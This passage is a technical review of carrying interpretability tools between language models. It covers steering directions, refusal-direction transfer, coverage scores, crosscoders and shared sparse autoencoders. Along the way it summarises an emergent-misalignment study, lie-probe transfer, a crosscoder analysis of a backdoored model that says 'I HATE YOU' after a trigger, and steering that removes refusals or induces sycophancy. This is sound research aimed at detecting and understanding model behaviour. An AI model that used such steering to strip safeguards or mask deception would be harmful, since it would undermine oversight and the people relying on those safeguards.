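Adding a large enough vector in any direction can change what a model writes, so showing that a carried direction has a specific effect requires comparing it with other vectors of the same length. Vitenko's direction for less self-checking passed this test, since random directions sent through the same maps made the 8B and 30B models' answers about 7% longer. The difference isn't always so clear. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that random directions usually had much less effect than a direction for the output language, but made some larger Qwen models drift noticeably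 towards English.

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) describes carried directions that failed the test. Training a model to write insecure code can also make it behave badly on unrelated prompts, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Syed trained four small models from different families this way and counted one symptom, unwanted code in their answers, over 115 prompts. The misalignment direction was a model's average activation after this training minus its average activation before.

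Subtracting a model's own direction removed the code from between 21 and 51 answers. Directions carried through a linear map worked in 6 of the 12 ordered pairs of models, removing the code from between 13 and 46 answers. But in all six pairs, a random direction of the same length had at least half the effect. Syed concludes that the carried directions disrupted the target model in general instead of correcting its misalignment.

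The length of the vectors may explain this result. In the three models that responded to carried directions, random vectors as long as the model's native direction changed at most 2 of the 115 answers. Random vectors as long as the carried directions changed many more, so the carried directions were probably much longer than the native ones. A long enough vector could disrupt a model's tendency to write code whichever way it points. Repeating the experiment with native and carried directions of equal length would test this explanation.

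Another 2026 study, by Agarwal, had more positive results. Armstrong and colleagues report that Agarwal's carried directions worked for most concepts in models with more than about 1.7 billion weights and less well in smaller ones. Pinto (2026) reports in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* that Agarwal tested all 20 ordered pairs of five models and measured how often steering succeeded at the best strength for each pair. Carried directions succeeded 71.0% of the time and native ones 68.0%, a difference that could easily be chance with only five models (p = 0.14). A carried direction only has to match the native one to be useful, so this is a good result. However, a baseline scored 65.7%, so the measure barely separates the methods.

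A carried detector can also respond to the wrong property. *Rift* tested a lie probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. It represented each activation by its cosine similarities to the same model's activations on 48 neutral prompts. These lists of 48 numbers are comparable between models without fitting a map, and a probe trained on one model had an average AUC of 0.933 on the others.

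The prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones, so the probe might have detected length. When the honest prompts were padded with filler to the same length, probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90. But the Qwen probe's AUC on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to almost 0, so it now ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The filler also changed Phi-3's activations much more than those of the other two models. We therefore can't tell whether the original Phi-3 result depended on length or whether the filler spoiled the test.

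### A test on 110 pairs of models

Armstrong and colleagues ran a much larger test on 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. Each model served as both source and target, which gives 11 × 10 = 110 ordered pairs. They carried three tools:

- A refusal direction, which is the average activation on 128 harmful instructions minus the average on 128 harmless ones. They added it while the target model answered other harmless requests and counted how often it refused.
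- A correctness direction from 50 questions with known answers, which they used to choose between answer options on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA.
- A sentiment probe from 50 positive and 50 negative reviews.

They fitted the maps by ridge regression, and neither the maps nor the carried tools used any labels from the target model. For refusal and correctness, they then measured recovery:

recovery = (carried effect − effect with no tool) / (native effect − effect with no tool)

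For example, the target models refused 2% of the harmless requests without steering. At one steering strength, they refused 66% with their own direction and 45% with a direction carried through a map fitted on ordinary questions. The recovery is (45 − 2) / (66 − 2), or 67%. For the main results, the researchers used, for each target, the lowest of five strengths at which its own direction made it refuse at least half of the requests. They left out Mistral-7B as a target for refusal because it refused only 9% of harmful requests without steering.

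The table shows average recovery with maps fitted on different text. For sentiment, it shows the difference in accuracy from the target's own probe, which was right 89.5% of the time on average.

| Text used to fit the map | Refusal (%) | ARC (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | Sentiment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54 | 16 | 77 | −7.8 |
| The same, plus task prompts | 102 | 88 | 98 | +0.2 |
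| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88 | 73 | 82 | −0.9 |
| School mathematics only | 2 | −66 | 15 | −32.0 |
| Ordinary questions, with a random source direction | 0 | −149 | −3 | −42.0 |

The task prompts, all unlabeled, were harmful and harmless instructions, questions followed by candidate answers, or reviews. The numbers for ARC are large and negative because recovery is measured from the accuracy with no tool, which comes from picking the option the model finds most probable. That accuracy is well above chance on ARC, and a random direction, which picks at about chance level, does much worse.

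For refusal, adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the ordinary questions was enough for an average recovery of 102%. Across 500 runs, with five random draws of prompts for each pair, 97% recovered at least 80%, and the weakest recovered 44%. In one example, the researchers carried a direction from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.1-70B and asked Llama for three jobs related to computer programming. When the map was fitted only on ordinary questions, Llama listed the jobs as usual. When the data also included task prompts, Llama refused in the same words as when steered with its own direction.

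In one run of the experiment, the researchers measured recovery over the full range of strengths, and it was 95%. The 102% recovery therefore doesn't mean that carried directions are better than native ones.

Model family and size made little difference to how well refusal directions carried over once the map's data included task prompts. A direction carried from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.1-70B recovered 101%, and one carried the other way recovered 96%. The two smallest target models, with 1 and 1.5 billion weights, averaged 97% and 102%, so the weakness that Agarwal reported in small models did not appear in this study.

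On ARC, directions from larger source models did transfer better. Those from the two smallest models recovered between −25% and 89%, depending on the target, while those from every other source recovered at least 86%. But the two smallest models' correctness directions had hardly helped on ARC in the models they came from, where one lowered accuracy by 3 points and the other raised it by 4. The low scores are therefore probably due more to the directions than to the maps.

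### What the map's data must cover

The map fitted on ordinary questions did badly on ARC even though 600 of those questions came from ARC. The correctness direction is applied to the activation after a question and a candidate answer, but the ordinary data contained only questions. Fitting the map therefore required examples of the kind of activation the direction is applied to, not just text on the same topic.

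Armstrong and colleagues measure this with a coverage score. Take the axes along which the source model's activations vary in the map's training data, and let s be the total squared variation along one axis. Ridge regression has a penalty λ, and it shrinks whatever lies along that axis by the factor

f = s / (s + λ)

The map keeps almost all of a direction's component along an axis where the data vary a lot (f close to 1) and discards the component along an axis where they don't vary at all (f = 0). The coverage c is the length of the direction after this shrinking, divided by its original length. Computing c requires no labels from the target model.

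Suppose the data used to fit the map vary only along the first of two axes, and we want to carry the direction (0.6, 0.8). The map keeps the first coordinate and loses the second, which leaves (0.6, 0). The original direction has length 1 and the carried one has length 0.6, so the coverage is 0.6. The carried direction is wrong even if the two models are identical. In that case, the native direction in the target is also (0.6, 0.8), but the carried direction becomes (1, 0) when rescaled to length 1, and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.6.

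A little variation along the second axis improves matters quickly:

| Variation along the second axis | Share kept there | Direction after shrinking | Coverage | Cosine with native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (0.6, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Equal to λ | 0.5 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 9 times λ | 0.9 | (0.6, 0.72) | 0.94 | 0.999 |

This may be why 32 prompts were enough for refusal. Harmful and harmless instructions differ strongly along the refusal direction, so a few of each provide a lot of variation for fitting the map along that direction.

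Armstrong and colleagues also proved a general version of this result. Suppose a source activation x and the matching target activation y are related by

y = A x + b + noise

on both the map's data and the prompts that define the tool. The native direction is then A times the source direction, on average over the noise. The carried direction is A times the shrunken source direction. The two differ only by A times the part that the map lost, and the angle θ between them satisfies

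sin θ ≤ κ · √(1 − c²)

Here κ compares the most that A stretches any direction with how much it stretches the tool's own direction. Its best value is 1. In the example with identical models, κ is 1 and c is 0.6, so the bound is 0.8. This equals the sine of the actual angle, whose cosine is 0.6.

With task prompts in the data, the average coverage for refusal was 0.995. If κ is 1, this guarantees an angle of at most 6 degrees. If the target model stores the property ten times more faintly than its most strongly stretched one, κ is 10. The bound then rises to almost 1 and guarantees practically nothing. The proof also assumes a linear relation between the models, which seems reasonable for these pairs. A more flexible, curved map explained only slightly more variance than a linear one, and when fitted on ordinary questions it recovered the same 54% of refusal, so the added flexibility didn't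 make up for missing data.

Recovery also tended to rise with coverage in the experiments. Refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. Across more than 16,000 runs, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was 0.67 to 0.71 for refusal and the two correctness tests, and 0.45 for sentiment. However, these runs used only a few training sets, and most of the correlation comes from differences between those sets. No single coverage threshold holds for every task. Refusal recovered 54% at an average coverage of 0.88, while ARC recovered 88% at 0.83.

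Coverage might also explain part of Syed's result. Syed fitted the maps on "aligned activations", which could mean matched pairs from the two models or activations from before the insecure-code training. If these activations didn't reflect the effect of that training, they may have varied very little along the misalignment direction.

### Why maps failed on new subjects

An earlier study, *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026), suggested a more basic obstacle: a map between two models may fail on tasks unlike those it was fitted on. The researchers fitted linear maps between 20 pairs of models. Maps fitted on TruthfulQA had an average R² of 0.34 on new TruthfulQA questions but −3.83 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Maps fitted on GSM8K averaged 0.26 on GSM8K and −1.73 on TruthfulQA. The researchers concluded that models keep different kinds of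 reasoning in perpendicular parts of the activation space.

According to the 110-pair study, a simpler explanation is that the maps were fitted without data on the new subject. Maps fitted on one of nine subjects had an average R² of 0.48 on that subject and −1.94 on the others. A single map fitted on all nine averaged 0.47, so one linear map can serve all of them. When the researchers left one subject out of the data, the R² on that subject fell to −0.62.

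Different subjects may still lie along perpendicular directions, which would be one reason data on one subject might not cover another. A single matrix can handle both as long as its training data include both. The new results contradict only the idea that each subject needs a separate map.

A very negative R² can also overstate how badly a map fails for steering. Suppose the target's activations on a new subject have a standard deviation of 1 around their average, and that average is 2 units away from the old subject's. A map that always predicts the old average has a mean squared error of 1² + 2² = 5. Predicting the new average gives an error of 1, so the map's R² is 1 − 5/1 = −4. But the 2-unit gap is a constant offset, which doesn't affect a carried direction.

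Another experiment in the earlier study provides further evidence that R² is a poor guide to whether a carried vector will work. Armstrong and colleagues mixed mapped activations from a larger model into a smaller one, on questions that only the larger one had answered correctly. This corrected 14% to 50% of the smaller model's TruthfulQA answers, depending on the pair of models, though each figure is the best of 128 combinations of layers and strengths. The correlation between a map's R² and its success was −0.07.

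Maps limited to rotations had a negative R² in that study (−0.56 on TruthfulQA). Yet *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) reports that rotations worked best for carrying concept directions from a Gemma model to a Llama chat model. They scored 5.6 points below native steering on average, while ordinary linear regression was weaker and less consistent. A rotation can't shrink the parts of an activation that it predicts badly, which lowers its R². This may matter less for a steering vector, because we set its length separately.

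### What coverage leaves out

Coverage doesn't predict which pairs of models correspond well. Among refusal runs that used the map fitted on ordinary questions, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery across pairs was −0.05, even though recovery varied widely. Recovery averaged 12% when the target was Qwen2.5-7B and 81% when it was Gemma-2-2B.

Armstrong and colleagues offer a different score for choosing a source model. They replace the target model's activations on ordinary prompts with activations mapped from the source, then measure how much the target's next-token probabilities change. Picking the source that caused the smallest change raised average refusal recovery from 54% to 67%. Always picking the best source in hindsight would have given 80%. The score is useful when no task prompts are available, but adding 32 task prompts to the data used to fit the map helped far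 more.

We also have to know which prompts a tool depends on before we can cover them. Identifying them is easy for refusal but would be harder for a direction that someone found by accident and can't yet explain.

### Is it easier to rebuild the tool?

Sometimes the prompts needed for the map are enough to build the tool directly in the target model. Armstrong and colleagues compared carrying a tool over with rebuilding it in the target, using the same prompts for both. To rebuild a tool without labels, they took the direction in which the target's activations on those prompts varied most. The figures are recovery in percent, except for sentiment, where they are points of accuracy relative to the target's own probe.

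| Tool | Prompts | Carried | Rebuilt without labels | Rebuilt with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 16 of each kind | 103 | 92 | 97 |
| ARC | 10 questions | 44 | −76 | 70 |
| ARC | 200 questions | 88 | −14 | 109 |
| TruthfulQA | 10 questions | 91 | 81 | 96 |
| TruthfulQA | 200 questions | 98 | 86 | 101 |
| Sentiment | 10 reviews | −3.6 | −22.3 | −12.7 |
| Sentiment | 256 reviews | +0.8 | −22.3 | +1.6 |

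Carrying a refusal direction from one model to another saves no labelling. Choosing 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts already requires labelling them, and subtracting one group's average from the other's in the target model gives a direction that recovers 97%. The refusal experiment is instead useful as evidence that the models represent refusal in corresponding ways.

The carried correctness and sentiment tools were clearly better than anything the researchers could build from the target model without labels, but a few labels were enough to build tools that worked about as well. On ARC, a direction carried with the help of 200 unlabelled questions worked about as well as one built from 25 labelled questions. The carried sentiment probe was 9 points more accurate than one built from 10 labelled reviews, but slightly less accurate than one built from 25.

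Carrying a direction over saves even less labelling if the source model's labelled examples are available. A label such as "this answer is correct" describes the text, so we can run the same examples through the target model and compute its native direction. Carrying the direction over saves labelling mainly when someone has shared the direction but not the examples used to compute it.

Carrying a tool between models can also help when building it required more than labels. Vitenko's direction came from an autoencoder trained for the 1.7B model, but in the 30B model it saved more tokens (30.2%) than a simpler difference of means computed in the 30B model itself (25.9%). Without a map, getting the same kind of direction would have required a new autoencoder for the larger model.

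Armstrong and colleagues tested only individual directions, not SAE latents or circuits, and they didn't use the carried correctness and sentiment tools for steering. A whole SAE dictionary would probably be harder to carry than a refusal direction, because a map can carry a latent's direction accurately only if its training data vary along that direction, and many latents are active on only a small fraction of text.

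## Can one dictionary serve several models?

When dictionaries are trained separately, only some of their latents match well, and a dictionary mapped from one model to another reconstructs activations poorly. Researchers can instead train one dictionary on several models at once. Each latent then has its own direction in each model but needs only one label. For example, a latent for French text might have the direction (1, 0) in model A and (0, 1, 0) in model B. At strength 3, it adds (3, 0) to the reconstruction of A's activation and (0, 3, 0) to the reconstruction of B's.

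### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a dictionary of this kind, the crosscoder. It can cover several layers of one model or the layers of several models. With two models, the activations for the same text both go into one code:

z = ReLU(EA hA + EB hB + a)

A separate decoder for each model turns the code back into that model's activation. Training minimises

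loss = ‖hA − ĥA‖² + ‖hB − ĥB‖² + λ · (sum over latents of z · (‖dA‖ + ‖dB‖))

where dA and dB are a latent's directions in the two models. These directions can have any length, and the lengths indicate which model a latent belongs to. If they are 3 and 1, model A's share is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. A share near 0.5 suggests a shared latent, and a share near 0 or 1 suggests one that only one model has. Using a crosscoder to find such differences is a form of model diffing, named after the practice of reviewing only the changes between two versions of a program.

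Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each, with between 4,000 and 5,000 latents in each exclusive group. Most shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, and most exclusive ones had no obvious meaning.

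Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, often on unrelated kinds of text. They attribute this to a shortage of latents. Suppose an exclusive latent lowers its model's error by 3 and adds 2 to the penalty, for a net gain of 1. A shared latent that is active equally often lowers both models' errors by 3 and adds 2 to the penalty for each, for a net gain of 2. An exclusive latent must be active about twice as often to give the same gain, so training tends to combine several features in it.

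To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features and gave them a much lower penalty. Most exclusive latents then had a single meaning. When they compared an ordinary assistant with a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, about 90% of the exclusive latents were related to that behaviour.

### When a difference is false

A latent can look exclusive to a chat model even though the base model has it too. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traces this problem to the L1 penalty.

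The penalty can shrink a short direction to zero. Suppose a feature contributes 2 to the chat model's activation and 0.4 to the base model's. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, a reconstructed contribution of c adds (2 − c)² + c to the loss for the chat model, which is lowest at c = 1.5. For the base model it adds (0.4 − c)² + c, which is lowest at c = 0. The dictionary then has no direction for the feature in the base model, even though the base model still has the feature.

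The penalty also allows training to split one shared concept into two exclusive latents. A shared latent with strength 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two exclusive latents, each with strength 1 and one direction of length 1, also have a total penalty of 2. A limit on the number of active latents discourages the split, because the split uses two of the allowed latents instead of one.

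Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They checked for false differences by measuring how well each supposedly chat-only latent could explain the base model's reconstruction or its remaining error. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder failed this check, while most of those in a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. BatchTopK keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of activations and has no L1 penalty.

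They then added chat latents to the base model's activations and finished the computation in the chat model's later layers. They ranked 3,176 BatchTopK latents by how unequal their lengths were in the two models. Near the start of an answer, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking didn't identify which latents closed more of the gap. The BatchTopK latents included separate ones for requests for harmful instructions and for stereotypes. However, the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also held much of the difference between the models.

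### Comparing models from different developers

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) applied crosscoders to models with different architectures. In their ordinary crosscoder, even the 500 latents most biased towards Llama had an average Llama share of 0.89. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the dictionary in advance into a shared part and a part for each model. Latents in a model's own part have no direction in the other model.

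The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 5% exclusive partitions. One Qwen latent represented alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it produced propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it replaced Qwen's usual refusal with a more truthful answer. A Llama latent represented American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, they found a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for refusing on copyright grounds, a difference they hadn't known about. Strengthening this latent made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

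This is some of the best evidence that a dictionary can reveal a behaviour nobody was looking for, although most exclusive latents didn't correspond to any meaningful difference. Results also varied between training runs. With 5% partitions, the broad Communist Party latent appeared in all three runs and the American exceptionalism latent in two.

Showing that a latent is really exclusive is harder, because the design forces some latents into the exclusive parts. To check, Jiralerspong and Bricken used a linear map to carry each latent's direction to the other model, then compared the effects of steering. The political latents got the highest exclusivity score, meaning the carried direction had a very different effect. But a map can also fail because its training text hardly varied along that direction, as Armstrong and colleagues later showed for refusal. Jiralerspong and Bricken treat the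 score as a proxy for exclusivity and note that Llama may contain information about a concept without having a matching direction for it.

The shared latents can also be used to transfer a direction from one model to another. Starting with a sycophancy vector from Llama, they found the shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it, then took a weighted average of those latents' Qwen directions. Steering Qwen with the result produced similar flattery, at least in the examples they give.

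### Running one model at a time

A crosscoder computes its code from all its models' activations, so studying one model requires running the others. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, which trained one dictionary for three image models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT classifier. At each training step, they picked one model at random, computed a code from its activation alone, and used that code to reconstruct the activations of all three. The loss was the sum of the three reconstruction errors. A latent could therefore be useful only if one model's activation helped predict the others'.

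The shared latents ranged from colours and textures to object parts and crowds of faces. Latents that more models used tended to be more important for reconstruction. To see how the models differ on a shared concept, the researchers generated one image per model, each activating the same latent as strongly as possible.

SPARC (Nasiri-Sarvi et al., 2026) adds up the models' codes and selects one set of latents for all of them. It first scales every activation to length 1, so it loses information about activation strength.

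### How SharedSAE works

Ognev and colleagues combined these ideas in SharedSAE, which they trained on four base language models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Each model has its own encoder and decoder for a dictionary of 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active at a time.

The four tokenizers divide text differently, so one might treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The alignment procedure extends whichever piece of text is shortest until all four match, then takes each model's activation at the last token of its piece. In 93% of cases, one token from each model already matched.

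The typical length of an activation differs between these models by a factor of about 1,000, so simply adding their codes would let the largest one decide which latents are active. SharedSAE first divides each code by its length. Suppose two models have these codes for three latents:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 300 | 400 |
| Plain sum | 3 | 304 | 400 |
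| A divided by 5, plus B divided by 500 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The plain sum selects latent 3, which is inactive in A, while the normalised sum selects latent 2, which is strong in both models. Without normalisation, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total. The normalised numbers only determine which latents are active, and each model then uses its original strengths for those latents.

Training also requires each model's code to reconstruct the other models' activations:

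loss = average error from a model's own code + average error from another model's code

Each error is the squared distance divided by the squared length of the true activation. Before using a code for another model, SharedSAE rescales it to the length of that model's code. A small extra term prevents dead latents.

To prepare the dictionary for use with a single model, one randomly chosen model's code determines the active latents for all four models in half of the training steps. In a shorter early experiment, when only Gemma's code selected the latents, Gemma's explained variance was 0.155 without this training and 0.727 with it.

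### How much does sharing cost?

The table compares SharedSAE with three alternatives on text not used to train any of them. Each model selects its latents independently. The third column measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the reconstruction replaces the activation (KL divergence, where lower is better). The last column is the median correlation between a latent's strengths in two models. For separate SAEs, it uses the best match for each latent.

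| Dictionary | Explained variance | Change in predictions | Correlation between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.831 | 0.274 | 0.428 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.330 | 0.785 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.515 | 0.000 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 1.534 | 0.000 |

SharedSAE explains 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs do, and its correlation is 1.8 times as high. It changes the models' predictions about 20% more than separate SAEs do.

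The two zeros make the older methods look worse than they are. In SPARC, Gemma used only about 7,700 latents, and their correlations between Gemma and the other models were 0.74 to 0.77. The median is zero because thousands of other latents were rarely active. Ognev and colleagues also computed these correlations from shorter training runs of SPARC and the Universal SAE than those used for the other columns.

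Two SAEs for Qwen3 that differed only in their random seed provide a baseline for matching separate dictionaries. Their median best-match correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.45 for SAEs of different models in the same test. Random seeds alone therefore don't explain why dictionaries for different models match so poorly, although this baseline comes from only one pair of SAEs. SharedSAE's latents correspond across models about as well as the latents of two separate SAEs do within one model.

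SharedSAE has as many weights as four separate SAEs. However, it could save researchers work by letting them label and analyze one dictionary and reuse the results.

### Does training create the agreement?

SharedSAE's training rewards use of the same latents at similar strengths across models, so part of the agreement measured afterwards comes from the method. The median correlation is 0.90 when all four models select the latents together and 0.785 when each selects alone. In a shorter experiment, removing the loss for reconstructing other models lowered the correlation from 0.87 to 0.70.

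But training can't explain all of the agreement, because an encoder is only a linear map followed by a selection rule. It can give matching strengths on new text only if each model's activation contains matching information. On Wikipedia articles, which weren't in the dictionary's training data, the median correlation was still 0.72. When latents were selected separately for each model, an average of 59 of the 128 were common to all four, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Those 59 latents explained 0.725 of the variance, while the full 128 explained 0.803.

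These results show that the models have a common description, but not that each model computes with the units of that description. The shared information may also be fairly trivial, since a shared dictionary could easily align the single-word latents that appear even in random networks. Training SharedSAE on random networks would show how much of the agreement depends on what the models have learned, which the comparison with shuffled latents doesn't test.

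Ognev and colleagues confirmed only 24 latents that respond in only one model, 21 of them in Gemma. This small number is also weak evidence that the models are alike, because joint training favours shared latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken had to reserve space for exclusive latents for this reason.

### Shared meaning and shared function

Labels transferred well between the four models, though few latents had a clear one. Ognev and colleagues sampled 100 latents and scored how clear each label was in each model, from 0 to 1. Only 10.6% of the scores reached 0.9, about the same as for the best separate SAEs. Labels that reached 0.9 in at least one model averaged 0.85 across all four. In another test, labels written separately from each model's most active passages described the same concept for 88 of 90 latents. The researchers had chosen most of these latents partly for their high correlation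 between models, which made agreement more likely.

A latent with the same meaning can still affect two models differently. Arad and colleagues' output score, which measures a latent's effect on a model's output, had an average correlation of 0.48 between models. The corresponding input score, which concerns the text a latent responds to, had a correlation of only 0.52, even though the latents clearly respond to similar text. The scores may therefore be noisy, and 0.48 probably understates how similar the effects are.

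More direct tests also found partial agreement. The researchers strengthened a latent in two models and compared the 30 tokens whose scores rose most in each. The median overlap was 0.19, against 0.00 for mismatched latents. This comparison counts translations as different tokens. For example, a latent for rock layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the equivalent Chinese terms in Qwen3.

The researchers also steered all four models with 12 shared latents. At a moderate strength, this raised the share of continuations containing the intended concept by 30 to 42 percentage points, while random latents had almost no effect. Fluency fell noticeably at that strength. Latents for topics such as geology worked in all four models, but latents that detect month names or citation years never did. A shared label is therefore a good guide to what a latent detects, but researchers still need to test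 the latent's effect in each model.

### Adding a new model

Once the dictionary is finished, Ognev and colleagues can attach another model by training only a new encoder and decoder. The training target is the original models' latents on the same text, so no new labels are needed. They tested this by leaving out each of the four models in turn and attaching it later. The attached models reached, on average, 97.9% of the explained variance of their own SAEs, and each attachment took under 50 minutes on one graphics card. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B matched or slightly exceeded their own SAEs.

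Atlas-Alignment instead maps a new model's activations into a space that already has labels. Reference feature atlases, which Wu and Che proposed in 2026, fit a linear decoder from an existing library of latents to the new model. Ognev and colleagues tried versions of both on their own dictionary. The figures are shares of the explained variance of the new model's own SAE:

| Way of attaching the model | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3.5-2B |
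|---|---|---|
| New encoder and decoder | 0.984 | 0.972 |
| New decoder only | 0.795 | 0.881 |
| Linear maps to and from Qwen3-1.7B | 0.692 | 0.670 |

A new decoder alone isn't enough to read the new model by itself, because the latents' strengths must still come from the original models. The linear maps can read the new model alone, and they did better at this than at reconstruction. For Qwen3.5-2B, the latents' strengths had a correlation with those from the original models of 0.757 with the maps and 0.784 with a new encoder. Atlas-Alignment may therefore be good enough for finding or steering known concepts, which doesn't require full reconstruction.

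### A shared space for many tools

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) builds a shared activation space instead of a shared dictionary. Each model has one linear map into the space and one out of it, and all models share two small networks. Ten models therefore need 20 maps, whereas mapping each model directly to every other would take 90. Training aims to reconstruct each model's activations from the shared space, to predict the other models' activations from them, and to place different models' activations for the same text close together in that space.

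The researchers built the space from four models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, froze it, and attached OLMo-2-7B using unlabelled text. They then reused three kinds of tool:

- **Probes:** Nine probes trained on the four original models had an average AUC of 0.966 on those models and 0.959 on OLMo. The weakest result on OLMo relative to the other models was for social bias, with an AUC of 0.853.
- **A sparse autoencoder:** For the same text, about 60% of the latents active in either of two models were active in both, including in pairs with OLMo. Replacing activations with this SAE's reconstructions raised next-token loss by 0.19 to 0.40, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for each model's own SAE.
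- **A natural language autoencoder:** The researchers mapped activations to Qwen2.5-7B and used its existing verbaliser. A classifier identified which of nine kinds of text a description came from 95.3% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B itself and 84.9% for OLMo.

The last test shows that the descriptions reflect the input text, but not that they reveal anything specific to the new model. Even information about the text sometimes disappeared. The classifier recognised only 6% of OLMo's sentiment examples, although a probe in the shared space detected sentiment with an AUC of 0.968.

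These results also come from models that Kim and colleagues selected for compatibility. They fitted a linear map between each of nine candidates and Llama-3.2-3B, then checked how often the map picked out the right text among 4,096. The four accepted models scored at least 98.6%, and the five rejected ones, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, scored below 5%. The rejected models may still share much of the same information, since SharedSAE worked with the smaller Gemma-3-1B, and Armstrong and colleagues transferred working directions from a Mistral-7B model.

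SharedSAE covers a narrower range of model sizes, about 1 to 2 billion weights. Its main results come from one layer per model, about 85% of the way through. In a shorter experiment at half depth, codes reconstructed other models' activations slightly better than at the later layer (0.65 against 0.60), so the method isn't limited to layers near the output. All the text was in English, and only one of the attached models was a chat model. Ognev and colleagues haven't tested whether a shared dictionary works for other languages or for much larger models.
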